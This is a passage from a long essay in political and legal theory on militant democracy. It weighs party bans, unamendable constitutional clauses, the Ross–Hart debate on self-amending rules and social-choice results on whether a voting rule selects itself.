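The evidence so far concerns results, which Kelsen left out of his argument. Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman, political theorists who share his opposition to militant democracy, argue from both principle and results in "What's Wrong with Militant Democracy?" (2017). In Baume's account, they accept that self-government involves risk and that a democracy may try to reduce it. But "the medicine must not be more dangerous than the infirmity", and they think militant democracy fails this test.

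A government can use the power to exclude democracy's enemies against its ordinary rivals, and so damage democracy itself. The Estonian coup closely fits this pattern, since the men who removed Larka were running against him. Baume takes the danger seriously and adds a less dramatic example from West Germany, where the state barred people with far-left sympathies from public service. She doubts that this clearly protected democratic institutions. But she also says that doing nothing is dangerous, because anti-democratic parties can use their freedom to gain power. Someone has to weigh these risks against each other, so a useful theory must consider both.

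Loewenstein's wartime work shows how broadly governments can define an enemy. He advised an inter-American committee that recommended that governments detain dangerous nationals of the Axis states, or deport them if they could not hold them securely. Latin American governments sent more than 6,000 people of German, Japanese and Italian origin, including Jewish refugees from the Nazis, to internment camps in the United States, often on weak evidence. The historian Udi Greenberg discusses Loewenstein's part in this campaign in *The Weimar Century* (2014). Most of the detainees were foreigners in wartime, so the case differs from a ban on a party of citizens. But officials had to guess who was dangerous, and many based their guesses on a person's origin.

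The political theorists Anthoula Malkopoulou and Ludvig Norman, whom Baume quotes, object that militant democracy shows a "deep-seated mistrust of the people's ability to govern themselves". The charge fits Loewenstein, who praised rule by liberal-minded men, and Päts, who treated the voters as patients. It fits less well where voters themselves support the restriction. Rune Møller Stahl and Benjamin Ask Popp-Madsen also criticise the elitism of existing theories, but they propose a popular model of democratic self-defence rather than abandoning the idea.

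### Courts and narrow tests

Defenders of militant democracy usually answer the charge of misuse by giving the decision to judges. Judges did restrain the government in Estonia in October 1933, when the Supreme Court annulled the interior minister's closure of the League's branch in Tartu county. The minister had closed it after public disorder, but the court saw insufficient evidence that the branch had planned the disorder. Six months later, after the coup, the same court refused even to consider complaints about Larka's candidacy and the closure of the whole League.

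A court of this kind can stop a minister who exceeds his powers, but it is much less likely to stop a ruler who has already sent in troops. Austria's government escaped such control by disabling its court. Loewenstein did not consistently favour judicial control. He approved of the tribunal's role in Czechoslovakia but also praised the country's highest courts for having "wisely refrained from being over-legalistic" about the government's emergency decrees. If judges should defer whenever the danger is great, they will offer the least protection when the government has the most power to abuse.

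In Germany today, the government or either chamber of parliament may apply to ban a party, but only the Federal Constitutional Court can impose the ban. The test is fairly narrow. In 2017 the court refused to ban the NPD, a small far-right party, because it saw no realistic prospect that the party would achieve its anti-democratic aims. Baume's recent examples of such disputes include the German debate about banning the AfD, the court's January 2024 decision to deny public funds to the NPD's successor, and the Greek supreme court's May 2023 decision to uphold a ban on the far-right Hellenes party.

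The German test protects parties that are merely unpleasant, and it would have required much better evidence than Päts had. But it permits a ban only once the ban would override many voters, which is the harm Kelsen counts. A party with 1 per cent of the vote is too weak to ban. Once it has 30 per cent, the court may be able to ban it, but the ban would take away the preferred choice of 30 voters in 100. If the party reaches 55 per cent, it may be choosing the judges who would rule on a ban.

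A test based on conduct avoids this. A state can dissolve an armed militia when it has 50 members, without waiting to see how popular its party becomes. The Finnish laws of 1933 and 1934 worked this way. They applied to every party with a private army, which gave officials less room to pick a target. But such laws do nothing about a peaceful party that openly promises to abolish elections.

### Can the voters draw the line themselves?

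Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman raise a further objection that better judges would not remove. They argue that any line between the friends and enemies of democracy is partly arbitrary, and that a democracy cannot coherently draw it by democratic means, because deciding who belongs to the political community has to come before any vote among its members.

Baume disagrees and gives the counterexample of a February 2020 vote in which a majority of Swiss voters approved extending the country's anti-racism law to cover discrimination based on sexual orientation. She argues that the voters drew a line between acceptable and unacceptable public speech by an ordinary democratic procedure. Swiss voters can also refuse to draw such a line, as they did in 1934 when they rejected the public order bill that Loewenstein thought moderate.

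Her example shows that the power to restrict need not belong to an elite. Opponents of the law could campaign and vote against it, and they kept their votes afterwards, so they can still try to repeal it. This makes the Swiss decision much easier to defend than a party ban, but it also limits what the example proves. The voters prohibited certain statements and acts, whereas Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman had in mind the decision that some citizens or parties can no longer compete for power.

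A referendum could settle that too, as long as the party has few supporters. If 10 citizens in 100 back it, the other 90 can vote to exclude it even if the 10 vote against the proposal. But if 55 citizens want to end elections, they can defeat any proposal to exclude them. The other 45 could win only if somebody first stopped at least 11 of the 55 from voting, and the referendum could not authorize that.

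## Is a vote to end voting a decision a majority is entitled to make?

One way to protect elections is to stop some of the 55 from voting. Another is to let them all vote and then refuse to carry out the result. The refusal is easier to justify if abolishing elections differs in kind from raising a tax, so that a majority may be entitled to raise the tax but not to abolish elections. Several writers have argued that it does. Kelsen did not answer most of them directly, but his theory suggests replies, some of them good.

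### Five years later

Suppose 51 of 100 citizens vote to abolish voting, and the other 49 vote against. Five years later, 21 of the 51 have changed their minds, so 70 citizens want elections back. The table shows how many people live under an order they reject, the number on which Kelsen bases his argument for majority rule.

| | On the day of the vote | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Voting ends | 49 | 70 |
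| Voting continues | 51 | 30 |

On the day of the vote, ending elections overrides two fewer people than keeping them would. If opinion then shifts at a steady pace, this advantage lasts about three months. Over the five years, ending elections leaves an average of 59.5 people under an order they reject, compared with 40.5 if elections are kept.

Nobody could know this in advance. Support for abolition might instead have grown from 51 to 70, and then keeping elections would have overridden more people, so the count alone doesn't settle the matter. But wrongly ending elections is harder to remedy than wrongly keeping them. If elections continue and 70 citizens come to want an autocrat, they can elect him, pass whatever ordinary laws he asks for and elect him again. Once elections have ended, 70 citizens who want them back have no procedure for restoring them. They may not even know they number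 70, because nobody counts them and each has reason to hide what he thinks.

The 51 can therefore get most of what they want from a government now without abolishing elections. They would need to abolish elections to keep that government in power after most people, perhaps including themselves, have stopped wanting it.

Kelsen observed in his 1929 book that even a person who voted with the majority finds out, as soon as he changes his mind, that he is not subject only to his own will. The law still binds him until he finds a majority for his new opinion. Kelsen used this point against qualified majorities, which make such a change harder. It is a much stronger objection to abolishing voting, which makes the change impossible by any vote. His reasoning suggests that what people want now should count, so the 51 have no lasting authority over the 70.

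Ordinary laws also let past majorities bind present ones for a while. The 51 may pass a tax that 70 citizens detest within a year. The difference, according to the Austrian judge Rudolf Thienel, quoted in Rijpkema's *Militant Democracy beyond Loewenstein*, is that a future majority can change the tax law but cannot return to democratic rule once a constitutional change has abolished participation. The 70 therefore have a reason to put up with the tax until the next election, but no such reason to put up with the end of elections.

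### Do the losers still have to obey?

In *Legality and Legitimacy* (1932), Schmitt devoted a chapter to the "equal chance" of achieving political power. In a parliamentary state, anyone who resists a statute breaks the law, whatever the statute contains. Schmitt thought that people could accept this only if every party had an equal chance of winning a majority and making the statutes itself. A majority that removes this chance also removes the losers' reason for obeying it. He imagined a party with 51 per cent of the vote that lawfully makes the other 49 per cent illegal, closes the door of legality behind it, and treats an opponent who kicks at the door as a common criminal.

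Schmitt added that the chance is never quite equal, even under an honest government. The government interprets vague phrases such as "public order", its orders are presumed lawful, and it can enforce them before any court has reviewed them. It can therefore gain a large advantage over its opponents without abolishing anything.

Kelsen could accept most of this, since he also insisted that the minority must be able to become the majority. His best reply is that Schmitt's argument explains why the 49 may stop obeying after they have lost their chance, but not why anyone may stop the 51 beforehand. Kelsen's legal theory doesn't require the 49 to obey either. Rijpkema cites the jurist Clemens Jabloner, who stresses that the validity of a law and the duty to obey it are separate questions, even when the law abolishes democracy.

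The reply about timing seems weak when the person deciding is an official. If the 49 will owe the new regime nothing once the vote takes effect, a judge has a good reason not to put it into effect, because she would be helping to create a power that nearly half the country has no reason to obey.

Schmitt saw that somebody has to decide which parties would shut their rivals out of power if they won. If the governing party decides, it can exclude its rivals. If each party judges itself, nobody is protected. A neutral third party would have to stand above parliament, so parliament would no longer have the last word. Kelsen accepted this and gave the task of guarding the constitution to a court, while Schmitt wanted to give it to the president. Vinx, in *Carl Schmitt and the Problem of Constitutional Guardianship*, argues that a presidential guardian protects individuals and minorities too little,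 and that the theory of popular sovereignty behind Schmitt's proposal has anti-democratic implications.

Schmitt's later career makes many readers suspicious of the whole argument. According to Croce, he argued before 1933 that the republic could survive only by banning both the Nazis and the Communists. In May 1933 he joined the Nazi Party. He called the Enabling Act a provisional constitution, and in 1934 he publicly defended Hitler's killing of his rivals. He had thus served a government that closed off the legal route to power to its opponents, just as he had described.

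This shows that Schmitt did not hold himself to his own principle, and it is a reason to examine what he wanted to protect. Croce finds that by the early 1930s Schmitt wanted to consolidate Germany around a limited set of majority groups with shared values, and that his idea of democracy required the systematic exclusion of minorities. But the point about equal chances does not depend on Schmitt's consistency or his aims. A convinced democrat can hold that the losers' obedience depends on their chance of winning later, and Vinx finds much the same idea in Kelsen.

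### Rulers one can remove

Karl Popper, a philosopher who left Vienna in 1937, used the term "paradox of democracy" in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) for the possibility that a majority could decide that a tyrant should rule. Someone who believes that the majority ought to rule has to accept the tyrant, because the majority chose him, but also has to oppose him, because under him the majority will not rule. Cliteur and Rijpkema note that the paradox already appears in Plato's criticism of democracy.

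Popper avoided the paradox of a majority voting to end majority rule by giving up the belief that the majority ought to rule. He defined democracy as a system whose institutions let people remove their rulers without bloodshed, and tyranny as a government they cannot remove that way. An election is then a device for getting rid of bad governments. Democrats accept its results because the device would not work otherwise, not because majorities have a special right to rule. If a majority destroys the device, democrats learn that no protection against tyranny is foolproof, but they can keep fighting the tyranny without contradicting themselves. Popper concluded that a consistent democratic constitution should rule out only changes that would endanger its democratic character.

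Kelsen could reply that nobody gains authority over others by defining a word. The majority may admit that they are choosing what Popper calls tyranny and still ask why his dislike of it should outweigh their wish for it. Popper would have had to agree that he could not prove them wrong, because he presented opposition to tyranny as a decision people make.

Popper's argument still answers one of Kelsen's charges. Kelsen warned in 1932 that democrats would fall into a fatal contradiction if they defended democracy against a majority, but people who value elections as a way of removing rulers can defend them against a majority without contradicting themselves. Popper does not show that the 51 are doing anything wrong, though, because he does not explain why removable rulers matter to people who do not currently want to remove them.

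### The decision that ends correction

Van den Bergh had offered an explanation of this kind in his 1936 Amsterdam lecture. Cliteur and Rijpkema report that he first set aside parties that use violence, because he thought it obvious that a state may act against them. He was interested in a party that keeps to the law, wins a majority and then lawfully ends democracy. Such a party can point out that every party would change the constitution if it had the votes. Van den Bergh wrote that he had once been devoted to the view that democracy must treat all such aims alike, but had given it up after much thought.

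Van den Bergh argued that in a democracy, the people who make the decisions ultimately also live with them. They notice the effects, and because the decisions are their own, they can revoke them. A democracy can therefore always correct itself by reversing its earlier decisions. Abolishing democracy is the only aim a party could achieve that would end this capacity. He concluded that a democracy may treat every aim equally except that one.

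The French jurist Milan Markovitch had published a similar argument in 1933. He held that every society needs the possibility of "reaction", by which people change a political system that weighs on them, and that every legal reaction is permissible except one that abolishes the possibility of further reactions. Rijpkema points out that this reasoning is circular if taken literally, because Markovitch calls democracy the best system on the ground that it permits reaction, but also defines democracy as the system that permits reaction. Van den Bergh needs a reason for valuing correction that does not already assume the value of democracy. The obvious reason is that people make mistakes, which Kelsen could not consistently deny, since he wanted the minority to keep its chance in case it was right.

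One objection is that majorities make other irreversible decisions, such as demolishing old buildings and sending soldiers to die. Rijpkema tells of a Dutch minister who at first refused to put a windmill of 1787 back on the list of monuments after it had burned and been rebuilt, because a replica is not authentic. A parliament that lets such a mill burn cannot get it back. But the voters can still correct the policy by dismissing that parliament and protecting the remaining mills, whereas after voting is abolished they cannot correct any policy.

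Another objection is that abolition can be reversed. In *Weerbare democratie*, Rijpkema (2015) calls abolition a decision that the people can never peacefully repair, but Spain suggests that "never" is too strong. Franco's successors restored elections largely peacefully, and in 1977 Spaniards voted freely for the first time since 1936. Still, they had waited four decades and could not use a vote to demand elections. The argument still holds on the weaker claim that abolition takes away the people's own means of repairing it.

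Kelsen's strongest reply is that permanently forbidding the abolition of elections also creates a decision nobody may correct, the choice of democracy. If 70 citizens sincerely conclude, after long experience, that elections were a mistake, an unamendable clause forces them to live with what they consider a mistake. On this view, if the case for democracy is that people can be wrong, the choice of democracy should be open to correction too.

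The clause takes only one option from citizens and leaves them in control of taxes, schools, war and everything else, all of which they would lose at once under an autocrat. It also leaves them able to find out what most of them think. The 70 might reply that the option they lost is the one they care about most, and that is a real loss. Van den Bergh's argument gives anyone who thinks voters are fallible a good reason to accept it. The argument gives no reason to someone who is certain that his leader will never need correcting, but Kelsen rejected that kind of certainty.

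It also matters how broadly a court understands self-correction. Rijpkema finds two theories in van den Bergh's lecture. On one of them, parties must endorse fundamental values such as freedom of religion before they may compete. On the other, a democracy may act only to protect its ability to correct itself. He prefers the latter because it is narrower and so harder to abuse. He names three things that self-correction requires:

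- evaluation, through the vote and free, secret and periodic elections;
- political competition, so that voters have a real alternative to the government;
- free speech, so that people can criticise policies and propose others.

By this standard, a bill that keeps elections but outlaws every opposition party is as serious as one that abolishes elections. A short postponement is harder to judge. The British parliament elected in 1935 extended its own term a year at a time during the Second World War, and there was no general election until 1945. Each extension would lapse unless parliament renewed it, which makes the case very different from abolition, though voters had no say in the renewals.

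*Mitigated democracy* objects to militant democracy in general, arguing that its supporters defend certain rights and the rule of law rather than the democratic procedure, which may itself endanger them. The objection fits the theory of fundamental values well. It fits Rijpkema's narrower theory less well, because voting and competing for office are the procedure, and his list includes free speech only because voters need it to judge a government.

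But the narrow test is easy to stretch. Cliteur and Rijpkema themselves wrote in 2012 that advocating religious law is always difficult to harmonise with democracy, even if the law applied only to family matters. They mention the SGP, a small Dutch Protestant party that wants legislation based on the word of God. A divorce law taken from scripture may be unjust, but the next parliament can repeal it. If self-correction is the standard, wanting such a law is not a ground for banning a party unless the party also means to prevent the repeal.

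### Can a people sell itself?

Cliteur and Rijpkema doubt the comparison critics often make between suicide and a democracy voting itself out of existence. A person who ends his life decides about himself, and one may think others should respect his decision. But a majority that ends democracy decides for a minority that wants to keep it, and for later generations who have no vote yet.

John Stuart Mill discussed a closer parallel in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that adults should generally be free to run their own lives, even badly, but that the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. He wrote that freedom cannot require that a person "should be free not to be free", because we let people make their own choices for the sake of their freedom, and the seller gives up all his later choices.

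If the law should not hold a man to a contract selling only his own freedom, the case for enforcing the vote of the 51 to end voting is weaker still, because they also gave away the votes of the 49 who refused. By the fifth year, 21 of the 51 want to undo their choice, like a man who sold himself into slavery and now wants to leave.

Mill's refusal is also limited to enforcement. The court won't send the seller back to his master if he leaves, but it doesn't punish him or forbid him to praise slavery, and he may serve for as long as he likes. In the same way, judges decline to hold anyone to a promise never to vote again, but the 51 may still follow a leader, campaign for him and vote for all his proposals.

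A follower of Kelsen can object that the subjects of an autocrat need not be slaves. The autocrat may leave their work, religion and family life alone, so they give up only one kind of choice. The objection is fair, because the comparison with slavery works only if freedom includes taking part in government, and Lagerspetz showed that Kelsen's texts leave that open.

Kelsen could also appeal to his 1929 argument that in a democracy the freedom of the people as a whole replaces the freedom of the individual. The people would then be giving up their own freedom, and the 49 who want to keep voting would have no separate complaint. But Kelsen denied that the people have a single will, so he cannot treat the 51 and the 49 as one person to justify letting the 51 bind the rest.

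### What do citizens owe an anti-democrat?

Another argument concerns whether the 51, who want to take away others' votes, still have a claim to their own. Radbruch's answer changed, or at least hardened, after 1933. In his *Rechtsphilosophie* ("Legal Philosophy") of 1932, he wrote that democracy must be ready to hand the state to any political view that can win a majority, because nobody can prove which view is correct. The Nazis dismissed him from his chair at Heidelberg the next year. In 1934 he wrote that "Relativism is general tolerance – just not tolerance of intolerance", a line quoted in *The Symbolic Meaning Of Radbruch’s Formula* (2014). Scholars disagree about how far he had changed his mind.

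The formula is partly sound. If nobody can prove a political view, nobody is entitled to impose one permanently, and a relativist may say so to the 51. But the formula is also risky, because many peaceful people are intolerant in their opinions. A believer may think every other religion is false and still accept defeat at the polls, and Kelsen would rightly protect him. Radbruch's exception covered only absolute views that also reject the rules of the democratic game. His argument depends on that condition, because a conviction endangers nobody's vote until someone acts to take the vote away.

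Kelsen objected that a militant democracy violates political equality. Vinx (2020), in *Democratic equality and militant democracy*, replies that citizens owe equal political rights only to people who are willing to respect that equality in return. Without this condition, he argues, others could abuse our respect for their rights to dominate us. He concludes that restricting the political rights of people who reject this condition violates nobody's rights.

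Vinx's condition is attractive, but applied strictly it would exclude a great many people. In February 1959, about two thirds of the Swiss men who voted refused to give women the vote in national elections, and so declined to treat half of the adult population as political equals. Under the condition, Switzerland did not owe those men a vote. Yet in 1971 about two thirds of male voters accepted women's suffrage, so the male electorate corrected its own earlier decision. The example is also awkward for van den Bergh, because the women bound by the 1959 decision had no power to revoke it.

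Reciprocity is more convincing as a reason for the 49 to keep their own votes. They owe the 51 a fair hearing and a fair count, but they don't have to obey a demand to end all hearings and counts. That doesn't entitle them to take away the votes of the 51. A man who tries to cheat me in a sale loses his claim to the goods he wanted, but he still owns what he owned before.

The political theorist Alexander Kirshner defends something close to this in *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014). He holds that anti-democrats keep a claim to take part in politics. They pay taxes and send their children to school like everybody else, and a political system that shuts them out is less democratic. Democrats may intervene to stop them from taking away other people's chance to participate, but not to make the political system purer. They should also acknowledge what Kirshner calls the "democratic costs"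 of intervening. Rijpkema adopts the phrase and accepts that these costs arise even when a state bans a splinter group. To limit them, he recommends banning only the party, while welcoming its former members back into politics and leaving the issues it raised open for debate.

Kelsen would have agreed with Kirshner about the claim to take part, but he would have objected to letting anyone weigh that claim against the danger, since those who weigh them are rarely neutral. This is a serious practical objection to bans. It has less force against a refusal to abolish elections, because that refusal leaves the claims of all 100 citizens intact.

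### Banning parties and entrenching elections

Party bans and unamendable clauses protect democracy against different groups and at different times, though people who discuss militant democracy often treat them as two versions of one defence. A ban is useful while a party is still a minority, and is meant to stop it from growing. An unamendable clause has no effect until a majority large enough to amend the constitution wants to abolish elections.

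Amending Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, normally requires two thirds of the members of the Bundestag and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states. Article 79(3) forbids some amendments altogether, including any that would affect the principles of Article 20, under which all state authority comes from the people, who exercise it partly through elections. Even a unanimous vote could not lawfully end elections by amending the constitution. Article 79(3) does not take away anyone's vote or ban any party. Article 21 provides for party bans separately.

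In *General Theory of Law and State*, Kelsen accepted unamendable clauses as legally valid. He reasoned that if a rule that makes amendment difficult can bind the legislature, so can a rule that makes it impossible, and that there is no legal ground for calling such a rule invalid by its nature. He could hardly recommend such clauses as a theorist of democracy, since he objected even to a two-thirds rule. But a judge on his constitutional court would still have had to enforce one that the constitution contained, even if the judge thought it unwise. Kelsen's legal theory therefore allows a democracy to deny a majority the power to abolish democracy, provided that the constitution already contains such a clause.

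France had such a clause. A constitutional law of August 1884 barred any proposal to change the republican form of government. On 10 July 1940, after the German army had defeated France, the members of parliament met at Vichy and voted 569 to 80 to let Marshal Pétain draw up a new constitution. He made himself head of a French State and adjourned parliament. The clause was valid law in Kelsen's sense, but no French court could annul the vote, and nobody else was in a position to enforce the clause.

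Bans instead have a problem of timing. Rijpkema thinks a state should wait until the danger from a party exceeds the harm to democracy from banning it. His example of a ban that came too early is that of the United Communist Party of Turkey, which had only just formed. His example of acting too late is Algeria, where the Islamic Salvation Front was close to a majority when the army cancelled the second round of elections in January 1992, and civil war followed. Refah, a Turkish Islamist party, lay between these extremes. It was the largest party in parliament, with 158 of the 550 seats, when the Constitutional Court banned it in 1998. The European Court of Human Rights upheld that ban in 2003.

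Müller has remarked that countries able to use militant democracy probably don't need it, and countries that need it can't use it. This describes party bans well but unamendable clauses less well, because a country can adopt such a clause in calm times, with little burden on anyone, and have it in place if a majority later turns against elections.

But an unamendable clause cannot replace a party ban, because a party that controls parliament can leave elections in the constitution and make sure it never loses them, by closing newspapers and disqualifying rivals. It never has to propose an amendment that a court could strike down. Judges then have to decide whether a series of ordinary laws, taken together, has ended political competition, and Rijpkema's three requirements give them at least some idea of what to look for.

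### Refusing the vote or silencing the voters

The arguments from equal chances, self-correction and Mill's contract all give officials a reason not to carry out the decision of the 51, but no reason to stop the 51 from arguing for it. Speeches against elections and votes to abolish them leave the next election in place, so voters can still correct the decision until somebody carries it out.

Cliteur and Rijpkema see why democrats might want to act earlier. They write that parties build up a majority against democracy over years, using free speech and free assembly. Yet they oppose censorship, because it would put Plato's *Republic* on a list of forbidden books, and they would let the state restrict propaganda only when it creates a clear and present danger to democracy. Their position depends on a prediction about what will happen if the state waits. Whether that prediction is right depends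 on the party, the police and the courts of a particular country, so it cannot be settled by arguing about the nature of democracy.

The best case for silencing people is therefore that a refusal may fail. The 51 may control the government when the court rules against them, and may replace or ignore the judges. This risk can justify disarming a militia and protecting the independence of the courts well before any such vote. It can justify banning a party only with good evidence that the party would use power to stop others from competing and that milder measures would not prevent this. The burden of proof should be heavy because a mistaken ban takes a choice away from people who may never have threatened anyone's vote, whereas the 51 can try again after a mistaken refusal.

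Refusal has drawbacks too. The 51 remain under an order they reject, and they may keep electing governments that despise the constitution they must obey. If the 51 become 70 and stay there, the judges will be defending elections in which most voters choose people who would like to abolish elections. Kelsen was probably right that this cannot last very long. But refusal gives the 51 time to change their minds and an election in which to vote differently if they do.

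## What happens when a voting rule is used to decide its own fate?

Whether officials should carry out a vote to end voting matters only if a voting rule can be used to replace itself. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued in 1958 that a rule of amendment cannot validly authorise its own replacement. The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in 1964, and Ross defended his view in 1969. *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* (2015) returns to their debate.

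Suppose 100 citizens live under a simple majority rule, and 60 of them vote to require two thirds for future changes. Ross thought that a new law is valid only if it follows logically from an older valid law. The reasoning would have to run like this:

1. A change is valid if and only if at least 51 citizens vote for it.
2. Sixty citizens have voted for a new rule, under which a change is valid if and only if at least 67 vote for it.
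3. Therefore the new rule is valid.

The old rule accepts a change with 60 votes and the new one does not, so the new rule contradicts the first line. A conclusion cannot follow from consistent premises if it contradicts one of them. Ross therefore concluded that the old rule cannot make the new one valid.

An obvious reply is that the two rules never apply at the same time. Peter Suber, in *Self-Application*, a chapter of his book on this paradox, thinks that Ross can resist this reply because the new rule still needs the old one as a premise, whenever each applies. *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* gives the reply more credit, arguing that the contradiction comes from a basic logic that cannot represent time.

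Ross knew that countries amend their amendment rules, and he explained this by an unwritten, unchangeable rule above the constitution. It requires citizens to obey the existing authority until that authority names a successor, then to obey the successor, and so on. This makes the two-thirds requirement valid, but it would also make a dictatorship valid. If 55 citizens name a leader as the successor to majority rule, Ross's rule requires everyone to obey the leader.

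### Hart's reply

Hart objected that making a law is not a deduction. He held that a legal system ultimately rests on what its officials and citizens accept as law. If they accept that 60 votes can raise the threshold, the new threshold is valid, even if a logician cannot derive it from the old one. Similarly, an official who resigns uses the powers of an office to give up that office, and people don't consider this illogical.

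Ross also objected that a rule about itself has no definite meaning. He compared it to the sentence "This statement is false", in which we can never identify the statement being referred to. Hart answered that a clause forbidding changes to a whole section, itself included, has definite content because it also refers to the section's other clauses. Ross then narrowed his objection to sentences that refer only to themselves, so it does not apply to ordinary amendment rules.

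Legal practice favours Hart. Suber counts 47 American states that have used their constitutional amendment rules to change those same rules, and he found no court that had struck down such a change. In *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, he adds that Ross's theory would make all new law impossible, because anything deducible from existing law is already law. That seems unfair to Ross, since each vote adds a new fact from which new law can be deduced. Suber argues more convincingly that if every law needs an earlier valid law to make it valid, the chain must either go back forever or end in something that is not a law, such as acceptance.

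Hart's theory explains when a rule is law, not when it deserves obedience. Under it, a vote to end voting takes legal effect if officials and citizens go along with it, but if they go along with a court that blocks it, the court's ruling takes effect instead. Hart wrote that when courts settle such unforeseen questions, "all that succeeds is success".

### Koray's theorem

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting rules, has a test for what happens when a rule is applied to itself. Voters rank the available rules by the outcomes those rules would produce, then use one of the rules to choose among them all. A rule is self-selective if it chooses itself.

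Koray and Slinko's *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* gives an example in which a familiar rule fails. Three voters, here called Ann, Ben and Cleo, rank five options.

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | a | b | c | d | e |
| Ben | a | b | c | d | e |
| Cleo | e | b | c | d | a |

They use the Borda count, which gives an option four points for each first place, three for each second place, and so on down to zero. Option b wins with 9 points, against 8 for a. They then use the Borda count to choose between keeping it and letting Ann decide alone. Ann would choose a, which she and Ben both prefer to b, so for this decision they both rank her dictatorship above the Borda count. Cleo prefers the Borda count. With only two options, the Borda count amounts to a majority vote, so it selects Ann's dictatorship by two to one.

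Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, proved that only dictatorship always passes this test, under these conditions:

- There are at least three options, each voter ranks them without ties, and the rule always produces one winner.
- The rule is neutral, meaning that it treats all options alike, whatever their names.
- The rule is unanimous, meaning that an option wins if every voter ranks it first.
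- The rule must choose itself whatever the voters' preferences are, and against any finite list of rival rules.

In the model, voters also know one another's preferences and care only about outcomes. When several rules lead to the same outcome, a rule passes if it chooses itself under at least one way of breaking the ties.

A dictatorship passes because Ann's own rule always gives her the option she likes best. No rival rule can give her anything better, so when she alone chooses among the rules, she can always choose her own.

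The last condition in the list is very demanding, because a rule has to choose itself even against rivals that no society would consider using. In particular cases, though, ordinary rules can easily pass the test of choosing themselves. Koray and Slinko describe 19 voters and four options for which the Borda count, plurality voting, plurality with a runoff, and a rule that elects any option that beats each of the others head to head all produce different winners. The voters then rank the four rules as they rank the four winners, so each rule chooses itself and the test gives no reason to prefer any of them.

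Koray and Slinko also tried removing inefficient rules, which sometimes choose an option when everyone prefers another, but dictatorship stays on the ballot because it always chooses the dictator's favorite option. An efficient rule that always selects itself against a sufficiently varied set of efficient rivals must be either a dictatorship or a rule that works in two steps. The second kind of rule discards every option that all voters agree is worse than some other, then picks the remaining option that one particular voter likes least.

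Koray's theorem needs three options, so it does not cover a single yes-or-no question. On such a question, the larger side already wins by simple majority and does not need a dictator. A different rule could help the 55 only in future votes.

### Barberà and Jackson's model

Barbera and Jackson's *Choosing How to Choose* (2000; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2004) studies voters who choose a voting rule before they know what they will be voting on. Each voter has a certain probability of wanting the next proposed change. A voting rule is the number of votes needed for a change, and voters prefer the rule that gives them the best chance of getting their way. A rule is self-stable if no alternative has enough support to replace it under that rule. For example, a rule requiring six votes is self-stable unless at least six voters prefer the same alternative to it.

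This test is weaker than Koray's because the existing rule stays unless another one defeats it, so it does not have to win a contest against every rival at once. The model also leaves out dictatorship, because it counts all votes equally.

When all voters are equally likely to want change, simple majority is self-stable. Each voter is more likely to be on the larger side of any split than on the smaller one, so each does best if the larger side wins. This holds even if each voter wants change only once in a hundred votes, so such cautious voters have no reason to prefer a high threshold.

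Simple majority can fail when voters differ in how likely they are to want change. Barberà and Jackson describe ten voters, six with a 99 per cent chance of wanting a proposed change and four with only a 1 per cent chance. The table gives the chance that a voter in each group gets the result they want, calculated from those probabilities.

| Votes needed for a change | Each of the six | Each of the four |
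|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99% | 1% |
| 6 (simple majority) | 95% | 7% |
| 8 | 1% | 99% |

The six would rather need only four votes, since one of them may occasionally side with the other four, and they have the six votes required to make the change. But once four votes are enough to pass anything, the other four can raise the threshold to eight. The six then want to restore majority rule but are two votes short. They gave it up for a gain of about four percentage points and lost nearly all their influence.

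Sensible voters might foresee this and leave the threshold at six. The model shows which rules would last once adopted, not how people arrive at them. In this society, only thresholds of seven and eight would last. Simple majority would not, although no other threshold gives the ten voters more of what they want in total.

Some societies have no self-stable threshold. In another of the paper's examples, three of five voters each have a 1/2 probability of wanting change, the fourth has a probability of 3/8 and the fifth 3/16. The first three prefer a threshold of two, the fourth prefers three and the fifth prefers four. If the threshold is three, the first three voters can lower it to two. The other two can then raise it back to three. A threshold of one, four or five does not last either. Barberà and Jackson prove that a self-stable threshold always exists if there are only two types of voter,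 or if the society never considers thresholds below a simple majority.

### One threshold for laws, another for the rules

Many constitutions avoid this instability by making it harder to change the voting rule than to pass a law. Barberà and Jackson describe such a constitution by two thresholds, the number of votes needed to make an ordinary decision and the number needed to change that first threshold. The constitution is self-stable if no alternative to the first threshold has enough supporters to meet the second.

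In their model, every society has a self-stable constitution of this kind. One that always works uses simple majority for ordinary decisions and requires unanimity to change that rule. At least one voter always opposes raising the threshold above a simple majority, and at least one opposes lowering it, so no change gets everyone's vote. Another sets the threshold for ordinary decisions at the median of the voters' preferred thresholds and requires at least a simple majority to change it. At most half of the voters want a threshold above the median, and at most half want one below it, so no change gets a majority.

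The familiar combination of a simple majority for passing laws and a two-thirds majority for changing the rules is not always stable. The paper describes a society of 16 voters in which 11 almost always want change and would prefer a threshold of six votes to the simple majority of nine. Those 11 make up just over two thirds of the voters, so they could lower the threshold.

California required a two-thirds vote to pass school bonds, but a simple majority could change that requirement by ballot proposition. In 2000, Proposition 39 lowered the threshold to 55 per cent. It passed with 53.4 per cent of the vote, which would not have been enough to pass a bond even under the new rule.

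### Two votes among 100 citizens

Barberà and Jackson keep the threshold for changing the rules fixed. The 100 citizens in the earlier example, who decide everything by simple majority, can change that threshold too. Sixty of them could vote to require a two-thirds majority for all future changes, including any change to this requirement. Or 51 could vote to let one person decide everything. The table adds a vote to require unanimity for comparison.

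| New rule | Votes that created it | What it takes to go back | Who can prevent that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 60 | 67 votes | Any 34 citizens |
| Unanimity | 51 | 100 votes | Any one citizen |
| One person decides | 51 | That person's consent | That person |

The two-thirds rule makes it harder to change course, but citizens can still do so by voting. If the 40 who opposed the rule still oppose it, 27 of the 60 who supported it have to change their minds to bring back simple majority. Under the old rule, 11 would have been enough. Kelsen objected to qualified majorities for this reason.

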